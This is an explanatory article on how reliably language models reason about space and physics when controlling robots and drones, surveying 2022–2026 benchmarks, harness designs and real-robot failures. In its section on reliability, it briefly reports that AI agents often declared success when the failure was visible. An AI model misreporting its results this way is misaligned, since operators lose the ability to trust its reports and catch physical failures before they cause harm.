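# Reliability of language models' spatial and physical reasoning in robot and drone control

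## How a language model controls a robot or drone

A general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can control a robot arm, humanoid, car or drone. The model receives pictures from the machine's cameras and writes commands, which other software turns into motion. Models used this way take images as well as text, so they are called vision-language models (VLMs). Below, "the model" means a VLM unless the text names another kind.

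Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares a robot to other tools a language model can call, such as a calculator or a web search. He sees the newest models starting to overcome their predecessors' slow responses, poor spatial intelligence and limited understanding of causes and physics. Isola says that because of these limits, many people thought for years that language models might help with high-level planning but could not take full control of a robot. He adds that even the newest models may still be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most in safety-critical work.

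### From instruction to movement

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put the cup on the shelf. The instruction goes to the harness, the software that gives the model images and tools and passes on or refuses its commands. The harness sends the model the instruction, one or more camera images and the current position of the arm. The model replies with a command, for example to move the gripper 8 cm forward and 3 cm down with the fingers open. A low-level controller turns the command into signals for the motors. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the harness sends them to the model for the next command.

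The gripper here is the end effector, the working end of a robot arm. Its pose is its position and orientation. A gripper in the right place but pointing the wrong way may be unable to close around the cup. Coordinates also need a frame of reference, which is an origin and a set of axes. A cup 50 cm from the camera may be 80 cm from the robot's base and 3 m from the door. If the model outputs a position in the camera's frame and the controller uses it as if it were in the robot's frame, the arm goes to the wrong place even though the measurement was correct.

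Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, built a harness of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Each movement command contains a shift in metres, a rotation, a gripper setting between 0 and 1, and a limit on the number of control steps. The harness adds the shift to the measured starting position:

*p*(goal) = *p*(start) + Δ*p*

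It applies the rotation to the starting orientation in the same way. The controller then covers the distance in steps of at most 1 cm and 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). By default it takes up to ten steps per command, so one command moves the gripper about 10 cm at most. The model then receives new images and the difference between the target pose and the pose the arm reached. On four simulated household tasks, an attempt took 24 to 35 commands on average, depending on how much depth information the model had. The model has to plan the motion itself. The controller rejects commands that the joints cannot carry out, but Zhou and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee a collision-free path or a successful grasp.

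Two standard robotics methods convert the target pose into motor commands, and the Galbot Team (2026) used both in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper at the target. Proportional-derivative control then drives each joint towards its angle, pushing harder the further the joint has to go and damping the motion so that it does not overshoot. This inner loop runs many times a second and does not involve the language model.

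Keeping a legged robot upright through direct motor commands would require about 83 commands a second, and a language model responds far more slowly than that. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that a typical turn with one or two images takes 5 to 15 seconds without extended reasoning. With high reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds. Experimenters therefore often pause the simulated world while the model computes, which they cannot do with the real world. In one of the Galbot Team's tests, 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, nearly three hours in total.

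A closed-loop controller observes the result of each command and corrects the next one, while an open-loop controller runs a fixed sequence without observing the results. Berman and colleagues tested open-loop control by giving models a map of an L-shaped hallway, but no camera image, and asking for the whole list of walking commands in advance. An early error in such a list carries through to the end, whereas in a closed loop the model may notice the error in the next image.

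Drone control follows the same chain with different parts at the end. The model outputs a point to fly to or a speed and direction, and an onboard flight controller adjusts the rotors many times a second to follow the command. Unlike an arm, which can usually hold still between commands, a drone has to hover, and wind may push it away from the position the model used to choose its next command.

### Kinds of command

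The control interface is the kind of command a model may give. The commands below are illustrations, ordered roughly from most to least delegation.

| Control interface | Sample command | What other software still does |
|---|---|---|
| Named skill | "Pick up the cup" | Finds the grasp and makes the whole movement |
| Program | "Until the cup is within 5 cm, look, then move 2 cm towards it" | Runs the loop without asking the model again |
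| Gripper position or waypoint | "Gripper to x = 0.42 m, y = −0.10 m, z = 0.35 m, pointing down" | Calculates joint angles, or rotor speeds on a drone |
| Velocity | "Forward at 0.3 m/s, turn left at 10 degrees per second" | Coordinates legs, wheels or rotors |
| Joint angle | "Elbow to 0.52 radians" | Drives the motor until the joint reaches the angle |
| Torque | "2.5 newton-metres at the elbow" | Supplies the motor current |

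A program can contain any of the other entries, so *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats what a command specifies and how the model issues it as separate choices. It defines six kinds of content: joint targets, relative movements, steps of fixed size, absolute poses, points marked in the image, and skills. The model can issue each kind one action at a time or inside a Python program that loops, branches and checks the cameras by itself. Joint commands look much the same on commercial hardware. *Controlling the Nero Robotic Arm with OpenClaw*, a robotics forum post, lists a function that takes seven joint angles in radians, and a variant without smoothing that the post says to use with caution.

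A language model that controls a robot by choosing named skills doesn't have to work out most of the geometry. A model that specifies gripper positions must work out that geometry itself, and one that issues torque commands must also account for weight and balance. The same model can therefore seem competent with one interface and incapable with another.

### From SayCan to GPT-6 Astra

Early systems kept the language model away from the geometry. In April 2022 researchers at Google presented SayCan, described by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their starting point was that a language model can give a reasonable answer that is useless to a robot. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner where there is none. SayCan restricted the model to a repertoire of prepared skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and gave each skill two probabilities.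 The language model estimated how likely the skill was to be a sensible next step. A separate function, which the researchers had trained on robot experience, estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the current situation. The robot ran the skill with the highest product:

score = *p*(sensible next step | instruction) × *p*(skill succeeds | current state)

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the cup" a score of 0.6 and "go to the table" a score of 0.3. The cup is in another room, so picking it up scores only 0.1 for feasibility, while going to the table scores 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the table. On 101 tasks with a real robot, the feasibility estimate nearly doubled performance compared with versions without it. The language model processed only text, and all information about the scene came through the trained function that estimates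 feasibility.

Google followed in March 2023 with PaLM-E, which could process images. It still produced English instructions, which a smaller model translated into movement (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). In July 2023, RT-2 eliminated the need for the smaller model. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, took existing vision-language models (VLMs) and trained them further on demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months. Given an image and an instruction, the trained models output numbers that encode robot motions. A model that does this is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

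An RT-2 command consists of eight whole numbers. The first indicates whether the task is over, the next three move the gripper, three more rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. Brohan and colleagues define the position numbers as displacements from the gripper's current position, each on a scale of 256 steps, whereas Lee, who gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", explains them as coordinates to move to. RT-2 ran in a closed loop, with a new image before each command, and the largest version managed one to three commands a second. Its physical skills were limited to the range shown in its demonstrations, but it could apply them to objects and instructions that the demonstrations had not included.

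OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is not a dedicated robot model, on 3 September 2026. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that it can output the exact positions a gripper must reach, with pauses of seconds between movements. Two months earlier, Berman and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in their tests, completed 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when it had to specify the gripper's movements itself.

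By October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) had tested Astra on eight real robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid. The tests were zero-shot, with no task demonstrations or task-specific training, and the model had no ready-made skills such as "pick" or "place". However, people had written down joint limits, camera positions and safety constraints for it, as well as suitable grasp points on some robots. On the humanoid, existing low-level controllers handled the fast control needed for locomotion, and the model's deliberation took up about 90% of each run.

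General models and VLAs can also work together. In what the Galbot Team calls hybrid control, a VLA named π0.5 proposes movements and Astra accepts or replaces them. In 50 simulated trials, 85.6% of the control steps followed the VLA's proposals. A success rate from such a system measures how well the two models perform together and is weak evidence of what Astra could do alone.

### Three abilities behind one score

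The usual measure in this field is the success rate, the share of trials in which the machine completed the task. It reflects at least three abilities at once. To put a cup on a shelf, a system has to locate the cup, the shelf and its own gripper in three dimensions, plan a motion that keeps the arm and cup from hitting anything on the way, and predict physical effects, such as whether the cup will slip, tip over or push another cup off the shelf.

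GPT-6 Astra failed in each of these ways in simulated tests by Zhou and colleagues. When it estimated the distance to objects from ordinary images and camera data, its average error in three examples ranged from 1.9 to 3.8 cm. A gripper that opens 8 cm has half a centimetre to spare on each side of a 7 cm cup, so an error of that size can spoil a grasp unless it is corrected using later images. When asked to put a mug in a microwave, the model chose the right object but repeatedly tried to grasp it from above, where the microwave door blocked the arm. In another task, it had to put a bowl in a drawer. Opening the drawer and fetching the bowl were both reasonable steps, but the model opened the drawer first without allowing for the way it would then block access to the bowl.

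*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overall score hides such differences because it does not identify which physical requirement limited the system. In a button-pressing task in *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, never touched the button. Three other leading models pressed it beyond its 3.5 mm of travel, with forces of 70 to 138 newtons. The benchmark counts all four as failures, but better distance estimates would not help the three models that found the button and pressed too hard.

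A fluent description of the scene is not evidence of any of the three abilities, partly because a model can often produce the right words without using the picture. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "desert" when asked where camels live, because the two words often occur together in its training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from image benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. This is largely a fault of the benchmarks and does not show that the models ignore pictures when they have them. Berman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 controlled a robot arm slightly worse when a written description replaced the camera image, so these models did get some information from the image that the description lacked.

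Even an accurate description of a scene leaves out most of the information needed for a motor command. "The cup is on the table, to the left of the plate" fits many arrangements, but a gripper needs one set of coordinates. Berman and colleagues observed this problem when Claude Opus 4.6 steered a real four-legged robot through an office, with a crosshair drawn on the camera image. The model recognised a small trash can, stated that it was to the left of the crosshair, and concluded that the way was clear. The can was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, got a leg caught, and dragged the can for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

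### What "reliable" means

Reliability here covers how often a system fails, how bad its failures are, and whether anything catches a failure before it does harm. A highly capable system can still be unreliable. *RoboColosseum* (2026) found that general models can match or outperform vision-language-action models (VLAs) at manipulation, but that even the strongest systems of either kind completed few of their tasks.

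Reliability depends on more than a system's average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to assess whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes with changed conditions, and signals when it is likely to fail. They measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. Two robots with the same 80% overall success rate can therefore score differently. A robot that succeeds in 80% of attempts at every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds at four tasks out of five and always fails at the fifth scores 1. The second robot's operator knows which task not to assign it. Rabanser and colleagues developed the measure for software agents, but it also applies to robots if each task is repeated often enough.

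They leave severity out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe behind many harmless runs. The same problem arises with robots and drones, where a cup that ends up 2 cm from its place and a cup that falls on someone's foot each count as one failure. A collision rate measures the share of trials in which the machine hit something, but not how hard it hit.

Several safeguards can catch a failure. Software can check a plan before the machine moves, a command filter can block or alter unsafe commands while the motors run, and the model can look at the result and try again. The last safeguard depends on the model recognising its own failures, and Bai and colleagues found that agents frequently declared success when the failure was visible. In the real-robot tests of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, an operator held an emergency stop throughout, and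 a person judged the outcome without relying on the model's statement.

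## Reading positions, distances and directions from images

A robot's camera produces a grid of coloured pixels, but gripper commands are specified in metres and angles. To produce a command from an image, a system has to recognise which pixels belong to the object, estimate the object's distance and orientation, and convert the result from the camera's frame of reference to the robot's. Models recognise common objects well but are much less consistent at the later steps, especially when a question involves rotation or a second viewpoint.

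### From pixels to a position

Suppose the model has found a cup, and its centre lies at column *u* and row *v* of the image. The standard formula for turning that pixel into a position in front of the camera appears in the work of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Geo3R*, a method that supplies models with geometric measurements:

*x* = (*u* − *c*ₓ) × *z* / *f*

*y* = (*v* − *c*ᵧ) × *z* / *f*

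The point (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ) is the centre of the image, *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, and *z* is the depth, meaning the distance straight ahead of the camera. A single image supplies *u* and *v* but no direct measurement of *z*.

If depth is unknown, the same image could show many different scenes. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a mug 8 cm wide at a depth of 0.5 m covers 800 × 0.08 / 0.5 = 128 pixels, and so does a pot 16 cm wide at 1 m. If the object's centre is 200 pixels to the right of the image centre, the mug would be 12.5 cm to the right of the camera's axis and the pot 25 cm. An error in depth therefore also shifts the estimated sideways position.

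Knowledge of the world can narrow this down. Most mugs are about 8 cm wide, so a system that recognises a mug can work backwards to its depth, although a toy mug would mislead it. A second camera offers a more dependable solution. Two parallel cameras see the same point in slightly different columns, and the depth follows from the shift:

*z* = *f* × *b* / *d*

Here *b* is the distance between the cameras and *d* is the shift in pixels. With cameras 6 cm apart, the mug shifts by 96 pixels and the pot by 48. An error of one pixel changes the estimated depth by about half a centimetre for the mug and 2 cm for the pot, so precision falls quickly with distance. The method also requires matching the same physical point in both images. A depth camera avoids the problem by measuring *z* directly.

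Orientation takes up to three more numbers, and the image may not show enough to determine them, for example if a mug's handle is hidden. Once a system has an object's position and orientation, it can describe the scene from that object's viewpoint by subtracting the object's position from everything else and rotating the axes to match the object's orientation. If a person faces the camera and a cup is 40 cm to the right of them in the image, the cup is 40 cm to the person's left.

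A general-purpose model doesn't have to do these calculations explicitly. It can answer directly from the image or leave part of the work to other software. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash pointing at objects in an image, matching points between two views and drawing three-dimensional boxes. A harness can combine such a point with a depth camera's reading, so the model only has to supply *u* and *v*. Google DeepMind (2026) called pointing the foundation of spatial reasoning when it introduced the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April.

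### Rotation and changes of viewpoint

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models on 2,739 multiple-choice questions about household objects, cars, faces and simulated tabletops. The easier questions ask which of two objects in a picture is further left or nearer. In the hardest, the model sees a tabletop from the front and has to work out how it would look from the side or from behind. GPT-5 did best of the models, with 78.5% correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 75.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.0%, and people scored 91.2%.

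Scores varied widely between the tasks included in the average. The researchers corrected for guessing with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on relations between objects in a single tabletop picture. It scored 0.12 at judging from before-and-after images whether a household object had turned clockwise, while people scored 0.93. It scored 0.22 at picking out the image that showed a tabletop from a new side, while people scored 0.86.

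Many models also answered from the camera's viewpoint when the question specified another. In one test, they saw two photographs of a person turning their head and had to say which way it turned, either from the viewer's perspective or from the person's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 97% of the time about the viewer's perspective and 17% about the person's. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model was usually giving the viewer's answer to both questions. GPT-5 scored 81% and 78%. People did worse than GPT-5 on the questions about the viewer's perspective. If someone facing a robot with Gemini's bias asked for "the cup on my left", the robot would tend to reach for the wrong cup.

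Misreading the images does not explain all of these errors. In some questions, the prompt already stated which object was closer in the front view, and the model only had to work out the view from another position. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 answered every such question correctly for the view from behind, which only requires swapping "closer" and "farther". For views from the left or right, which require turning depth into a left-to-right order, their kappa scores were −0.12, 0.14 and 0.53 respectively, compared with 0.89 for people.

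Wang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in 18 tasks with 17,493 questions, taken from three existing benchmarks. GPT-5 averaged 65.9%, against 41.7% for random guessing. The researchers then used separate programs to estimate depth, camera tilt and each object's orientation, and gave the model these measurements as text. The table shows five of the tasks and compares models with random guessing because the results do not include a human score.

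| Task (accuracy, %) | Chance | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is nearer | 50.0 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 93.8 |
| Which of two objects is higher | 50.0 | 72.9 | 53.3 | 72.0 |
| Left or right, from an object's own viewpoint | 50.0 | 56.6 | 62.5 | 78.9 |
| Which side of one object faces another | 25.0 | 40.7 | 42.6 | 65.0 |
| Which way an object faces, as seen by the camera | 25.0 | 30.0 | 35.5 | 39.3 |
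| Average of all 18 tasks | 41.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 |

Both models could put objects in order of depth, but were close to chance at identifying which way an object faced. Height is hard to judge because a high object in the distance can appear lower in the picture than a nearby one, and Gemini 3 Flash did little better than guessing until it had the measurements. When three different models had the measurements, removing the picture before the final answer lowered their scores by only about 1.5 points each.

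### Positions in metres

Choosing "left" or "nearer" from a list doesn't show that a model can name a point a gripper can reach. *Embodied3DBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the kind of output a robot needs, with over 21,000 questions about simulated tabletop scenes. The six tasks are to locate an object or one of its parts, match a point between two views, judge distances and directions, find where to push or pull, predict the gripper's path, and choose a grasp point. Most tasks have one version in pixels and another in metres.

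The scores run from 0 to 100. For most tasks, the researchers convert each error, such as the distance between the predicted and true points, to a score that falls as the error grows, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. The table gives the results for the three-dimensional versions. Its last two columns show Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, before and after additional training on 1.3 million questions from the same simulation pipeline.

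| Task in 3D (score out of 100) | People | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects and parts | 46.6 | 31.7 | 21.0 | 61.5 |
| Matching points between views | 66.1 | 29.2 | 42.1 | 68.4 |
| Distances and directions | 72.7 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 78.1 |
| Where and which way to push or pull | 42.7 | 53.1 | 28.5 | 72.1 |
| Path of the gripper | 68.6 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 65.5 |
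| Grasp point | 70.2 | 57.0 | 39.4 | 89.3 |
| Average | 61.2 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 72.5 |

GPT-5 had the highest average of the untrained models. It chose the right direction between two objects 88.7% of the time, but scored 8.7 at drawing a three-dimensional box around an object. People also did poorly at locating objects, probably because hardly anyone can state a position in metres from a photograph. People don't need that skill to pick up a cup, because they can watch their hand and correct its movement. The human score is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy a robot needs.

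Zhang, Liu and colleagues also sorted GPT-5's errors. In the largest group, 36.3% of errors, the model understood the scene but picked the wrong part of it, such as the wrong part of an object to act on. Another 28.6% were inaccurate 3D coordinates, and 19.8% were inaccurate image coordinates. Better depth estimates alone would not fix most of these errors. Extra views of the scene raised GPT-5's scores on six 3D subtasks by 0.2 to 2.7 points.

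Training had a much larger effect. After it, a model with about 4 billion parameters scored higher on average than both GPT-5 and people. The training questions came from the same simulator as the test, so the result does not show how well the skill would carry over to a real kitchen, but it does make it unlikely that the weakness is built into this type of model.

### Results for newer models

SpinBench, Embodied3DBench and the Geo3R comparison all used models that predate GPT-6 and Claude 5. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for both families. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four computer-generated views of a room. Three show the same scene, and the fourth shows it after a change, such as an object being moved or rotated. The model has to pick the changed view without being told which object changed.

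GPT-6 Astra Pro was right 39.7% of the time and Claude Fable 5 19.3%, compared with 83.3% for people and 25% for guessing. Astra Pro scored 92.1% when two objects had swapped places but 27.2% when one had moved. On rotated objects, it scored 7.2% and people scored 76.0%. None of the six models reached 10% on rotated objects.

Scores below chance are possible here because the researchers deliberately included misleading views. In one example, a basketball is absent from two of the pictures, but in one of them its usual place is outside the frame, so a model looking for the picture with a missing object can choose the wrong one. In an earlier set of 100 questions, the researchers replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal one. Astra Pro then found every swapped and deleted object, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. The 39.7% score comes from deliberately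 difficult comparisons, so a robot with a clear view of its table should do better.

Other recent tests also show that models have trouble with viewpoint. *SpatialSkill* (September 2026) reports results on the City-Cube benchmark, where the best model scored 51.9% on questions about seeing a scene from another position and people scored 87.4%. The gap was only about 5 points on questions that depended more on general knowledge. *StateSight* (August 2026) measured how well models reconstruct a spatial arrangement that they cannot see directly. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.3%, 18.7% and 7.3% on the three tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.3%, 33.3% and 28.3%. When the models wrote out their working, Sonnet 5's score on the last task rose to 30.0%, but GPT-5.5's fell to 23.3%.

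Google trains its Gemini Robotics-ER models specifically for this kind of work. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reported that the latest version had the highest accuracy of the models compared on ERQA, a set of 400 questions about robot scenes that Google introduced in 2025. Google made this comparison on its own benchmark, which scores answers to questions, so the result doesn't show how many centimetres off the model's positions would be.

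### What helps a model that controls a robot

If models lack spatial information, supplying it should make them better at controlling robots. Berman and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a simulated arm in kitchen scenes and a simulated four-legged robot.

On the arm, they tried a depth map, in which colour stands for distance, and an overlay that outlined and labelled the objects. Neither made much difference. They also tried a cursor, a small red cross that the model could move across the gripper camera's image. For any point the model chose, the tool returned the name of the object there and its distance. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% (3 of 50 trials) to 32% (16 of 50). Every other model they tested with the cursor also improved considerably.

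For the walking robot, the most useful aid was a compass that added the robot's heading in degrees to each image. It helped every model at every reasoning setting. A depth overlay had little effect and slightly hurt the stronger models. Replacing the forward view with one from a camera behind and above the robot helped only some models. On eleven navigation tasks, this change lowered Claude Opus 4.6's combined score by 3.6 points out of 100, but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7. The view from behind helped most when the robot had to keep track of its own position.

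Berman and colleagues conclude that the models mainly needed better orientation rather than a different view of the scene. The depth map gives distances across the whole picture, while the cursor gives one distance, for the point that matters. Other results fit this conclusion. When Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues placed a depth map beside each SpinBench picture, nearly every model they tried it on became less accurate. When Cao and colleagues gave exact camera information for 100 of their questions, accuracy rose from 24% to 61%. Wang and colleagues got their improvement by writing measurements out as text.

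The cursor experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the distance from that of recognizing the object, because the tool also named the object under the cross. Such a tool can be exact in a simulator, but a real depth camera's readings are noisy and often unreliable for glass and shiny metal. Mythos Preview still failed about two attempts in three with the cursor, so other problems remained, such as aligning the gripper or keeping hold of the object.

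*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the bottleneck. One of its tasks is to count the blocks of each colour in an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. People got all the counts right for 93.3% of objects, and the best of 16 models did so for 7.2%. The researchers trained a small program on the numerical representation of the picture that enters the language part of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. This program recovered all the counts for 65.0% of objects, while the model itself answered correctly for 3.0%. Training only the language part on the same kind of task raised the model's score to 68.6%. Before that training, most of the information was reaching the language part, which had not learned to use it.

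In the comparison mentioned earlier, Berman and colleagues replaced camera images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, which had been best at answering questions about images. Older Claude models controlled the arm better with the descriptions than with the images, which suggests that they had trouble getting precise spatial details from the images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse without the images, and Gemini's performance dropped more.

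### Two failures on a real robot

The same researchers also tried some of the aids with Opus 4.6 controlling a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. A green crosshair in the middle of the image sometimes helped. As the robot walked down a hallway, the model detected that the hallway was drifting to the left of the crosshair, inferred that the robot was facing too far right, and corrected its course.

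The model was using this crosshair when the robot walked into the rubbish bin described earlier. It had judged the bin safe because the bin lay to the left of the mark. But a crosshair shows only where the camera points, and the robot's body needs room on both sides of that line. With the 800-pixel camera from the example above, a bin 1 m away whose centre appears 100 pixels left of the crosshair is centred 12.5 cm to the left. A robot 30 cm wide takes up 15 cm on each side, so it would hit the bin. To predict the collision, the model would have had to combine the bin's direction, distance and width with the robot's width. A coloured depth overlay did not prevent such errors. At a corridor turn with plants and a water cooler, the model often discussed the colours but steered towards the obstacles instead of the open space.

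The other failure involved Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI. Its task was to find an overturned table marked with a large blue X, about 25 feet (7.6 m) behind the robot. The robot was facing a glass door. The model recognised the table in the door's reflection and sent the robot charging at the glass, but the researchers stopped it before it did any damage. The model had identified the right object but mistook the reflection's position for the table's. An accurate distance estimate might not have helped, because a reflection looks as far away as the full distance light travels from the table to the glass and back to the camera. The model needed to recognise that the glass was a surface and that the table might be behind the robot.

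Berman and colleagues describe these as individual runs, too few to give a failure rate. The most common failure in the table task was stopping the robot too early, outside the 1 m that counted as reaching the table. Many models did this, and it also happened in simulation.

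## Calculating with coordinates and planning paths without collisions

When a model receives exact positions as text, its errors come from calculation or planning, not from misreading an image. In text-only tests, the strongest models of 2026 can track long sequences of moves and turns almost perfectly. Finding a route past obstacles is harder, and most of the route-finding tests described below used models from 2024 and 2025.

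### A worked example

Suppose a drone hovers at (2, 1, 1.5), measured in metres along the room's *x*, *y* and *z* axes, where *z* is height. It started out facing along the *x* axis, with the *y* axis to its left, and has since turned 90° left to face along the *y* axis. Its sensors detect an obstacle at the same height, 3 m ahead and 1 m to the left.

"Ahead" and "left" belong to the drone's frame of reference. To find the obstacle in the room's frame, a program rotates the measurement by the drone's heading and then adds the drone's position. For an obstacle *a* metres ahead and *l* metres to the left of a drone with heading *θ*, the formulas are:

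*x* = *x*(drone) + *a* cos *θ* − *l* sin *θ*

*y* = *y*(drone) + *a* sin *θ* + *l* cos *θ*

With *θ* = 90°, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so *x* = 2 − 1 = 1 and *y* = 1 + 3 = 4. The obstacle is at (1, 4, 1.5). A calculation that ignores the turn adds 3 to *x* and 1 to *y*, which puts the obstacle at (5, 2, 1.5), about 4.5 m from its actual position.

The drone now has to fly straight to (2, 6, 1.5). Clearance is the smallest gap between the surfaces of the drone and the obstacle along the way. If both are roughly spherical, it follows from their radii:

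clearance = smallest distance between centres − *r*(drone) − *r*(obstacle)

If the drone has a radius of 0.3 m and the obstacle has a radius of 0.5 m, the clearance is 0.2 m at the drone's closest point, (2, 4, 1.5), where the centres are 1 m apart. A gust of wind could push the drone that far. With the mistaken position, the closest point is (2, 2, 1.5), the centres are 3 m apart, and the calculated clearance is 2.2 m. A safety check that requires 0.5 m of clearance would stop the flight if given the correct position but allow it if given the mistaken one, even though the clearance formula is correct in both cases.

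Smaller heading errors can have the same effect. If the compass reads 100° instead of 90°, the formulas put the obstacle at about (0.5, 3.8, 1.5). The calculated clearance is then 0.7 m, and the flight passes the check.

### Keeping track of turns

Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, tested whether models make this mistake by giving them instructions such as "move right 2 steps and then forward 1" and asking for the final position on a grid. If the directions are fixed to the grid, a traveller who starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 1). If the directions turn with the traveller, the traveller turns right, walks two steps, then walks one more in the same direction, ending at (3, 0).

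When directions depended on which way the traveller was facing, GPT-4o gave the correct final position for 71% of routes on a flat grid, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for all of them. In the reverse task, models wrote the instructions from a list of coordinates. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, wrote every set of instructions correctly when directions were fixed to the grid, but only 47% when they depended on which way the traveller was facing. GPT-4o's score dropped from 89% to 67% with the same change.

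In their written working, the larger models often calculated the new heading after a turn and then ignored it in the next step, moving as if the axes had stayed fixed. In one case GPT-4o was facing negative *x*, turned right, and concluded that it was facing positive *x* instead of positive *y*. It got such turns right in shorter sequences. Sidhu and Hockenmaier suspect that models fall back on the standard axes because these are so common in their training data.

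Newer models have largely overcome this problem when it appears on its own. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a text-only benchmark that the company has since archived, describes particles on a board and lists 10 to 200 movements and rotations. The board itself can rotate, carrying the particles with it. Models must then say where a particle is or which way it faces. GPT-4.1 answered 15% of the 330 questions correctly, GPT-5 74%, and GPT-5.4 99%.

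A model that tracks its heading correctly can still make errors when this is one part of a larger problem. Gemini 3 Pro had also solved navigation tasks with fractional step lengths and turns that did not line up with the grid. Sidhu and Hockenmaier then asked it to follow a route, pick out two structures from a list of blocks that included distractors, and describe where one was relative to the other from its new viewpoint. Its average score was 0.62, where 1 means that all its direction words were correct. It sometimes confused similar shapes and sometimes swapped "in front" and "behind". Controlling a robot involves similar combinations of tasks, so a perfect score on turns alone is weak evidence that a model can do it well.

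### Distances and routes in furnished rooms

Unlike tests on open grids, *FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can plan paths around furniture. The benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gave 15 models text descriptions of 2,000 furnished rooms. Each description lists the coordinates, in metres, of the corners of the room and of every object. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,800 of the rooms, in which all furniture is rectangular and lines up with the walls. The other 200 come from scenes that people designed, and have irregular outlines and more overlapping objects.

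Each room has eight questions. Distances and angles must be within 2% of the true value. For the path question, the model lists the points of a route between two objects, and the route must stay at least 15 cm from everything else. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 a Python interpreter so it could write and run programs before answering. The table shows the results for the 200 human-designed rooms.

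| Task (accuracy, %) | Best of 15 models, no tools | GPT-4.1, no tools | GPT-4.1 with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two objects | 88.0 | 56.0 | 99.0 |
| Angle of the line between two objects | 74.0 | 55.0 | 96.0 |
| Which objects block a line of sight | 70.5 | 46.5 | 86.5 |
| How far an object can slide | 60.5 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Whether a new object fits | 85.0 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Free floor area | 35.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 |
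| Largest empty rectangle | 17.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Collision-free path | 33.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 |

The path scores count any route without a collision, however long, but the best model, gpt-oss-120b, still found one in only a third of the rooms. Valid paths were easier to find in tidier rooms. GPT-5 found one in 64.7% of the generated kitchens, compared with 28.5% of the human-designed rooms.

Some of the errors have little to do with arithmetic. When asked for the free floor area, models tended to subtract every object's area separately, so they subtracted the area under a lamp on a nightstand twice. Object names also affected the results. When Rodionov and colleagues swapped the labels but left the geometry unchanged, so that a "chair" had the shape and position of a bed, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the sliding task dropped from 60.5% to 40.0%. A robot whose vision system mislabels an object could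 therefore get a wrong answer about how far it can push the object, even if every coordinate is correct.

The newest models in this comparison, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, date from August 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover GPT-6 or Claude 5. It also limited the length of the models' output. GPT-5 had 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per answer for its reasoning and reply combined. The limit cut off about 4% of GPT-5's answers but about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so the low scores of some reasoning models partly reflect the limit.

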